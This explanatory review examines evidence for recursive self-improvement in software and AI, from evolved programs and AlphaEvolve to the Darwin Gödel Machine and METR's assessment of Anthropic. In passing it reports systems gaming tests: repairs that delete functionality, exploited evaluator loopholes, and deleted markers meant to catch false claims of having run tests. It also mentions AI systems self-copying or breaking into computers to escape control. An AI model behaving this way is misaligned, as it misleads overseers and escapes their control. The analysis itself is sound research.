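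Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Hector Zenil and his team evolved tables of ones and zeros, which stood for interactions between genes, towards fixed targets. They favoured mutations that reduced a table's description length, which they could only approximate. The tables reached their targets significantly faster than with ordinary random mutations. Some regular regions also stayed much the same from then on, and Zenil compared them to genes.

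This method should help when the target has a short description, but would probably slow the search down if the target has no pattern. Quanta Magazine reports that most experts doubt that living things evolve this way, because they know of no natural mechanism that could estimate description length and bias mutations accordingly. Spector was sceptical that the result would apply beyond Zenil's problem. He warned that rewarding short programs could remove apparent junk that later generations might have used. But his own group found that shrinking programs after they had evolved, sometimes to a quarter of their size, made them work better on new data.

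Zenil's group earlier found that changes which lengthened a network's description tended to give it more functions but also made it more sensitive to disturbance. Changes that shortened the description left it with fewer but more stable functions. A preference for simplicity might therefore speed up a program's early progress towards human-level complexity but hinder it later, when the program needs more functions.

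### Whether anyone had evolved software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) concluded that nobody had yet evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

Yampolskiy's examples of published work fell far short of that. Becker and Gottschlich's system, which they said could generate complete programs, took 5,700 generations to produce one that printed "hi" followed by some stray characters, and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Woodward and Bai reviewed the field in 2009 and found no evolved program with more than two nested loops. John Koza, who established genetic programming as a field, reported two patentable inventions from a run of almost 29 days on a thousand-node machine. Yampolskiy regarded the field's successes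 as optimisation and thought most of the progress came from using more computing power. He argued that if evolving programs kept producing new things, researchers would leave them running indefinitely, and that nobody did.

He considered several explanations, including faulty implementations and overly simple environments, but blamed the amount of computation required. Besides Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution, he cited a larger one from Mahoney, about 10⁵⁰ operations, which includes the chemistry of every bacterium over three billion years. Such estimates may explain why nobody has evolved a human, but not the failure to evolve a program that a programmer could write in an hour.

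Yampolskiy also gave a better explanation, that working programs are scattered too thinly for a search by small improvements to get from one to another. Earlier in the paper, though, he argued that if software were unsuited to evolution, the accepted explanation for the origin of species would be wrong too. This doesn't follow, because DNA and code can both undergo mutation and selection while differing greatly in what a typical mutation does. Conrad and Altenberg studied this difference.

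The argument for self-improving software doesn't require programs to evolve from scratch, because a seed AI starts as a working program written by people. Evolution has had some success in repairing such programs, though less than first reported. In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that their system, GenProg, had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real software at a cost of about $8 each. In 2015 Martin Rinard's group examined the repairs and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Most of the others amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality, which the tests had failed to detect.

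Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) tell 32 stories of such surprises in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They argue that evolution inside a computer is real evolution and that it can be creative, meaning that it can find solutions that are both original and effective. The stories support this, but many of them also show programs evolving to pass a test without doing the intended task, which would be a serious problem for premise 4. For example, when GenProg was used to repair a faulty sorting program, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in the list was out of order.

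AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, may come closest to meeting Yampolskiy's challenge. They started with empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations, and evolved a small neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for training one. Someone who had never seen the method might well need more than an hour to write that program. However, the researchers had divided every program in advance into parts for setting up, predicting and learning, and had chosen the test problems. The challenge was also about blind evolution, whereas language models can now replace random edits with informed ones.

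### What happens to software as people change it

Human programmers make informed edits, so the history of their software is evidence of how programs change when random errors are not the main obstacle. In the 1970s Meir Lehman and László Belady studied successive releases of IBM's operating system OS/360. The number of modules (separate parts of the program) grew at a steady rate, but the number that programmers had to alter for each release grew exponentially. Lehman later formulated several laws of software evolution, including one that a program in regular use becomes more complex as people change it, unless they do extra work to keep the complexity down.

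The amount of work needed to keep code simple matters a great deal for premise 3. If a program always had to spend half its effort tidying its own code, it would take twice as long to improve, which would hardly affect the argument. If that share kept rising towards 100%, improvement would stop. Lehman's law doesn't determine which will happen. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that the Linux operating system had grown at an increasing rate, although Lehman's work suggested that the growth of large systems should slow. More than half of its code consisted of drivers, which each handle a particular device and are largely independent of one another. This modularity may have kept each new part from making the next one harder to add, but the growth in code doesn't show how much more Linux could do.

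In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, software tester Bach (2007) makes a much stronger claim than Lehman did. He predicts that self-improving AI will run into a "Complexity Barrier", because more complex technology breaks down more often, and that the resources needed to get past it will "approach infinity". He argues that a program clever enough to surpass humans would need an even cleverer program to debug it, which would need a cleverer one still.

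Bach gives no data for this, and the regress isn't convincing. Programmers routinely find errors in systems that no single person fully understands, because noticing a wrong answer is often easier than understanding the whole program. In a reply to readers, Bach hoped instead for a gradual advance in which small reliability problems slow progress and people overcome them one by one. This fits the history of software much better. He also rightly asks how anyone would test a program for human-level intelligence, since a program can't select improvements that its tests don't detect.

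Max Daniel, a researcher on long-term risks, questioned the common intuition that an AI could easily improve itself because editing code is easier than brain surgery. Code may seem easy to modify only because programs are so much simpler than the minds that edit them. Rearranging matter on a hard disk isn't obviously easier than rearranging it in a brain. Programmers can change what is on a disk because they have invented languages that connect the hardware to human ways of thinking, and perhaps they could invent these only because the programs were simple. A program as complex as a human mind might then find its own code as hard to understand as we find our brains.

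Commenters replied that an AI would differ from a brain in other useful ways. Its developers would know how they had trained it, and it could try many changes on copies of itself. It would also learn the results sooner than someone raising a child does. Daniel accepted that copying was an important difference and that feedback would probably be faster, though he noted that slow tests in the real world could reduce that advantage. He wasn't sure that anyone had made the argument he was rebutting. But his point applies to premise 3, because a program can become harder to edit as it grows more complex, even if each edit still takes few resources.

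### Modular variation for AI

Erden argues that today's neural networks lack the kind of variation that a self-improving system would need. Training a network on a new task adjusts numbers throughout the network and tends to overwrite what it learned before. Mixing in old examples prevents this, but the store of examples keeps growing. He sees a related limitation in genetic algorithms, which tune predefined structures and rarely produce new ones. The main exceptions are methods that evolve rules of growth instead of finished designs, but even their results are far less complex than living things.

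A growing animal handles new demands more locally. Many nerve fibres spread into a developing limb, and those that reach a muscle stay while the others withdraw. Erden wants AI systems to similarly add parts where they need them and leave the rest alone. Useful skills would become stable modules, and a separate layer of controls would determine when each one is used. A system could then learn something new by changing a few controls, much as the altered fruit fly grew eyes on its wings without new genes. He thinks this would make recursive improvement possible, and that present methods cannot lead to it.

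The first half of this is more convincing than the second. Forgetting is a well-known problem in neural networks, and modules would probably reduce it. But a system can improve without solving it. Developers can train a new network on old and new material together, and a program can keep what it learns in ordinary files or rewrite ordinary code, which is often modular already. These methods may take a great deal of computing time, but they are still possible. Erden cites some early systems that follow his principles and reports promising results. Only much larger experiments could show whether their modules would stay separate in a system large enough to do what a human does.

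## Experiments in which language models rewrite programs

By 2018 nobody had evolved a substantial program from scratch by random mutation. A language model can make the mutations instead, an idea that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces to Evolution through Large Models, a method devised by Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI. Most systems of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The system picks a program that has done well so far and puts it into a prompt, often with its score and a few other good programs.
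2. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the program.
3. A test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. If the score is good enough, the new program joins the stock from which the system picks next time.

Everything except the second step is ordinary genetic programming. Lehman's group measured how much that step matters using a short program that checks whether an odd number of its four inputs are ones. They added up to five bugs and counted how often a single mutation repaired the program. With random mutations, the success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, and at five bugs no mutation worked. With a language model trained on programmers' edits, it fell only about linearly. A random mutation has to fix each bug by chance, so the probabilities multiply, but a model that recognises what the program is for can fix several lines at once. A larger share of its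 changes are therefore useful, even though the code is still as brittle as before.

Tests also provide more information when more candidates pass them. Testing a thousand edits by a language model, of which ten pass, provides up to 81 bits, compared with about 21 bits from testing a million random edits, of which one passes.

The model also adds information, because it was trained on a vast amount of code that people wrote. When it replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it is usually reproducing a method that somebody published decades ago. In Mahoney's model of a closed program, a language model that never changes would be part of version 1. A large model's parameters can fill hundreds of gigabytes, thousands of times the 78 megabytes that may separate a worm from a human, so his bound hardly constrains such a system. These experiments therefore test whether a program that starts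 with a great deal of human knowledge can keep improving, and they can't show whether a program could advance unaided from animal-level complexity.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores the candidate programs. Google's Gemini models write the changes, and the system returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its database. It also preserves variety, for example by letting several populations of programs evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't dominate.

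On about 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 takes 49. The saving grows with larger grids, because the method can be applied repeatedly to their blocks. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. When the developers switched off the evolution and had the models rewrite the same starting program each time, the results were worse, so the models' knowledge was not enough by itself.

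AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, and one of its results sped up Gemini's own training. It made a routine used in that training 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%. If every round of improvement cut another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. These speedups would produce the same Gemini sooner, so the gain resembles that of Yampolskiy's optimising compiler.

Improvement on a mathematical problem must end if the problem has a best possible answer, and a success in geometry doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at scheduling. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

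AlphaEvolve makes better mutations than Avida, but people still do much of the work, including writing good tests. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which goals and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which tried it on 67 problems, found that it would exploit loopholes in a loosely written evaluator instead of solving the problem, so the mathematicians had to close them.

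### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a test. It improves a *coding agent*, which consists of a language model and a *harness*, the ordinary code that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. The agent can edit the harness because the harness is also a program.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines a failed task and edits a copy of its own code to prevent similar failures. The edited copy then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a mediocre score, and the system may pick it in a later round.

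An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can change much of how it writes code, including its tools, its standing instructions and the order of its steps. It cannot change the language model or the search process, which includes the rules for keeping agents in the archive and the way the system picks parents.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes, found by trial and error, were roughly those human programmers had already worked out, such as viewing only part of a file or making several attempts and choosing the best. OpenHands, a comparable agent designed by people, scored 53.0%, according to a summary of *Darwin Godel Machine*.

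The researchers ran two controls. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents could not use their improvements to make further agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The other control had no archive, so each round had to build on the most recent agent. That version did much worse, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included some that scored lower than their own parents, as in Avida.

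Eighty rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have continued. The Decoder reports that a single run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 a round. With a fixed language model, the gains would presumably have levelled off eventually, since better tools only help a model do what it can nearly do already.

The Decoder also reports that the machine cheated in a separate experiment. The researchers wanted it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and they used markers to detect such claims. In some cases the machine deleted the markers. There is no sign that the benchmark scores rose this way, but the case gives some reason to doubt premise 4, because a program that can edit its own code may be able to edit the part that measures its performance.

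### Whether a better coder is a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at reprogramming themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that these two abilities often don't match, so a system that picks parent agents by their own scores on those tasks can miss an agent whose descendants would do better.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's potential from the scores of all its descendants, which is close to what Harris calls the lineage exponent. It outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3 in software, since it suggests that a system can select for evolvability directly, at least over a few generations. But people, rather than the machine, devised this way of choosing parents.

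A 2026 system called Hyperagents goes further by putting the agent and the procedure that modifies it into one fully editable program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits it with gains in several fields besides coding. An older system, STOP, tried a simple version of the same idea. It started with an *improver*, a program that takes another program and returns a better one, and ran it on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round when GPT-4 wrote the changes, but fell when weaker models did. That decline is worse than Yudkowsky's prediction that weak programs would gain nothing this way.

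But *Dalek* also cites a finding that automatically evolving an agent's harness does not consistently beat letting the original agent spend the same computing power on more attempts, and that the improvements carry over poorly to new tasks. Extra attempts can solve more tasks without making the agent more capable, so they may account for part of what looks like self-improvement.

A better way to test whether the ability to improve programs has itself improved is to give the old and new improvers the same starting program and the same budget, then compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a *swap test* in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Comparing a run with a changing improver to a run with a fixed one is not enough, because after a few rounds the improvers are working on different programs, and the results could differ because of the improvers or the programs. The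 Darwin Gödel Machine's control without self-modification has this weakness, so the comparison suggests that the ability to improve had itself improved but doesn't isolate the effect.

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those offered some relevant comparison, but only four ran a swap test or an equivalent. Sixty per cent of the 90 tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results, although Avida's identical populations had shown that evolution depends heavily on luck.

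The audit also found cases in which the score used for selection did not reflect the ability it was meant to measure. In one study, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while the share that was correct stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

### A-Evolve-Training

The agents described so far improved everything around a language model, but not the model itself. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a model by taking over its *post-training*, the further training that turns a general model into one that does particular tasks well. Their system trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron to solve logic puzzles for a public competition.

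In each of four rounds, eight identical agents received copies of the same training code. One ran it unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance, and the others each explored a different kind of change. Another agent collected the results, and a coordinating agent rewrote the research plan for the next round.

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
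| 0 | Starting code, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Better basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements, measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | More practice on the weakest kind of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Rebalanced data, new way of choosing the best version | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model's final score ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the best human submission. Its gains shrank from two points in each of the first two rounds to one point in each of the last two. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns, because there were so few rounds and the scores have only two decimal places.

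In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's main weakness, and raised the internal score for those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the agents later gave less weight to the equation puzzles, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The coordinating agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

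Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. Noticing the problem was useful, but calling it a discovery seems a little generous, because people had already given the coordinating agent fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The leaderboard also guided the search, so it wasn't an entirely independent test of the result.

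The agents could not alter the starting code, the evaluation or the coordinating agent's basic rules. Each round passed recommended settings and a list of dead ends to the next, but not its winning model. An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed. Shi and colleagues blame unnoticed variation that accumulated along with the intended changes. Progress depended on repeatedly returning to code that people had checked, which is small but direct evidence about premise 3.

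The system learned more about its task, and in that limited sense became better at improving the model. But separate coding agents did the research, so improvements to the trained model in round 3 did not make the agents more capable in round 4. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran one campaign with one base model and one benchmark. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

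The time and expense of each trial may matter more to the wider argument than the score does. Earlier experiments in automated research used models of about 124 million parameters, and a trial could finish in minutes. With 30 billion parameters, a training run takes weeks. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that a trial costs a thousand times as much, and it is too expensive for the agents to repeat just to average out the noise. So even if useful changes stayed equally common as a program grew, improvement could still slow because each change would take longer to test.

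*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a 12-billion-parameter model edited its own harness and received further training over two rounds of simulated customer conversations. On retail tasks, its success rate rose 11.8 percentage points from 73.2%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose 22.8 points from 43.9%. Each round cost at most $360. After two rounds, its performance no longer differed statistically significantly from that of three of the leading models.

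However, the larger models used the starting harness and little reasoning time, so the experiment compared a small specialist with untuned generalists. The gain in the rate of success on all four attempts at airline tasks was also uncertain, and could have been anything from zero to 32 points. Two rounds can't show whether the gains would continue, or whether the improved agent had become better at editing.

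### Five levels of self-improvement

With so many systems claiming to improve themselves, researchers have tried to sort them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) complains that the same vocabulary covers a model that revises an answer, a model that trains on its own output and an agent that rewrites its code. In September 2026, Duan and 34 other Chinese researchers proposed a ladder in a preprint called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels:

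1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt once it is in use.
5. It can redesign the process of improvement itself.

Duan and colleagues classified 491 papers, placing 75.4% at the first two levels and 5.9% (29 papers) at Level 5. They think coding offers the clearest route to higher levels because programs can be tested immediately, whereas feedback in robotics and medicine is slower and more expensive. Even in coding, they add, tests have to show that a change really improved the system, and nobody has worked out how to sustain gains over successive generations of models. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*

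The ladder ranks systems by how much of the process they control, regardless of how well they control it. A program that kept rewriting its own search method and got worse every time would still belong at Level 5. This may be why the 29 papers are compatible with the conclusion in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) that no system in use has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. Some researchers treat control and improvement separately. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), on robots that learn reusable skills, places its system at the first three levels and counts a gain as self-improvement only if it is measured against a control run.

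### Selection by developers and by an open environment

In all these experiments, people decided what counted as success. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal PNAS about what could happen if people no longer decided this. They call a system *evolvable AI* if its components, its learning rules or the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

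Evolution needs things that multiply, pass on their characteristics, and vary in ways that affect how well they multiply, but they don't need to have genes or cells. AI models already meet some of these conditions. Developers copy models, adjust them, combine them, and reuse the ones that perform best, as *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains in The Brighter Side of News.

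The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine fit this scenario. In an *ecosystem* scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and variants that are good at spreading become more common.

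The ecologist Tom Ray built an early digital ecosystem of this kind, Tierra, more than thirty years ago. Its programs competed for memory and processing time, and nobody rewarded them for doing anything else. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Hosts became resistant, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Much of this evolution made programs smaller. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, an early parasite had 45, and one later program could copy itself with just 22. In an open environment, a shorter program copies itself sooner, so selection can work directly against the climb in complexity described in premise 1.

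Competition can also lead to more complex functions, as an arms race between hosts and parasites repeatedly did in experiments with Avida. Competitors that keep improving could therefore provide the graded tests that self-improving software lacks, without anyone having to write them. But these tests would reward survival, so a program that learned to hide from its competitors would do as well as one that learned to reason.

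Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than living things for several reasons. What a model learns while in use can be passed on to its successors. Developers can merge useful parts of two models, much as bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance. And a language model can design an improvement instead of relying on a lucky mutation. The experiments above support this last reason, at least for programs with a good automatic test.

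Breeding AI systems isn't necessarily safe either. Thousands of years of selection have made farm animals easier to control, because farmers didn't select them for the ability to outwit people. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Imperfect control would also favour variants that could evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

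The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is further off. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes present methods as domesticated evolution, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. This description fits all the experiments in this section. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could make an ecosystem possible.

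Their reply rests largely on the precautionary principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. This principle supports regulation but doesn't make uncontrolled evolution any more likely. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators have no measurable criterion for when a system has moved from one scenario towards the other. The PNAS paper itself names two thresholds that AI has not crossed. People still maintain the hardware that AI systems run on, and the policies of companies that deploy them still limit open-ended evolution.

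## What has been observed in AI development

AI systems have learned to write software without first having to find food or avoid predators, so their development has not followed the order from simple animal to human. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the recent history of Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not view photos. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work unattended for more than 30 hours and build a complete office chat application. In 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, and Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

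### Tests that animals take

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a virtual arena in which researchers can recreate experiments from animal psychology to test programs. The program controls an agent that sees through one simulated eye and senses its own speed. The agent's body is simple, so a failure is unlikely to come from poor motor control. In a typical test, food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to infer that it is still there.

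In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of these tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 AI agents. The two groups did about equally well when they only had to navigate to the food. The children did much better than the agents at taking detours and remembering hidden objects, and both groups were poor at using tools.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested language models in the same arena. The models received pictures of the arena and wrote commands to move the agent. They completed some of the tests without special training, but children outperformed them. This shows that a model good enough to help with physics homework could be worse than a child at finding a ball behind a wall. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how AI would do now.

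### Simulated worms and flies

A more literal way to reach animal level is to copy an animal's nervous system. In 1986 biologists published the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and in 2011 volunteers in the OpenWorm project began trying to build a complete simulated worm. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 of the neurons in detail, together with a body and the fluid around it, and the simulated worm zigzagged towards food. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other, so the team had to adjust the strengths until the simulated activity resembled that of real worms.

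In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simpler model of a whole fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. They used it to predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they could test. But the model could not learn, and all its neurons had the same basic electrical behaviour.

These simulations are harder to get right than the abilities they reproduce. A cheap robot can steer towards a light without imitating any animal's neurons, so an incomplete simulation of a worm doesn't mean that software is still below the level of a worm. Some programs do research mathematics, while the most literal kind of animal-level program, one that simulates the animal's nervous system, is unfinished even for the worm, whose nervous system is one of the simplest.

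The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this kind of unevenness in 1988, writing that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. If ability depended on a single scale of complexity, a program good enough for research mathematics should have surpassed a six-year-old at every simple task long before. Calling a program "animal-level" or "human-level" therefore requires naming a task as well as a measure. A program could also reach human level at research without ever having been at animal level, in which case it would not have travelled the distance in premise 1.

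For self-improvement, the ability that matters most is AI research itself.

### What companies report about themselves

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its working programs in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure doesn't show how much human work Claude replaced. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 80% even though it has replaced none of the programmers' work.

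Anthropic's second figure is closer to what premise 2 requires. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means carrying out work from start to finish while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed, so an error in the models' judgement could affect both the work and the rating.

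Even if the rating is right, a quarter of the work is not enough to double the pace. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up a fraction *p* of the researchers' time, and now take *k* times less. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

With *p* = 0.26, the overall speedup can be at most 1.35, even if Claude works instantly. Any larger gain has to come from the other 74%, where people still lead but Claude helps them.

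OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that AI agents in its laboratory completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but 35% of the time at launching one. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

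In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to dispute forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that AI does much worse on the messier work inside OpenAI and Google. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a success rate can double to 46% and still be far below 80%. For premise 4, Naam's comparison suggests that a program's test scores may improve faster than its usefulness.

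According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about twelve times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR thinks they probably do save time now. But its new experiment gave unreliable results because many programmers declined to take part if it meant working without AI (METR 2026). Those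 who had most to gain from the tools were presumably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small.

### An outside check on Anthropic

In a May review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions. From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data that outsiders almost never see, including scores for three unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees.

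METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can check. METR's team disagreed internally and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

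The main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number, which allows comparison between an early model that failed most of the tests and a recent one that passes nearly all the easy ones. Anthropic's index rises steadily until about October 2025 and then about twice as fast, though the size of the increase in speed depends on the analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
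|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other laboratories included | 1.4 times |
| Allowing for one unusually large training run | about 1.4 times |

Lorica (2026) reports the third and fourth of these figures in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The last comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. If part of the steeper line is a single jump, the underlying pace has risen less than it appears. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR was not free to publish its main reason for its conclusion, and that the index was the main one it could share.

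Another weakness of the index is its scale. A ten-point rise near the top does not necessarily represent as much progress as a ten-point rise near the bottom, just as cutting a mile time from five minutes to four is much harder than cutting it from ten to nine. A different scale that ranked all the models in the same order could show more acceleration, or none. Rodriguez gives an example from METR that suggests the index may be too low. Scores on mathematical tests have not risen much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

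Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two of the reasons METR gives why the estimate might instead be too high. Progress on messy tasks may not have sped up as much, and Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was. A laboratory that starts behind its rivals can also improve quickly for a while by catching up.

### How much of the faster pace is due to AI

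METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress doubled, AI would have added about 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times what it was. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times what it was, AI would have added much less, about a third of the old pace.

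The published evidence for the 80% is thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and researchers told METR that AI had helped them. One said that colleagues could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. METR also argues that new staff, new data or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for so long.

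In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. This training uses large-scale trial and error to teach models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

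This is a strong alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also weakens the argument from duration, since OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024. But AI assistance was improving then too, and a public chart can't separate the two causes. The evidence that might is mostly unpublished.

METR sent Anthropic an assessment of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such redaction is common when companies share trade secrets, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgement about the question they would most like to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints the reply of Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's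 founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

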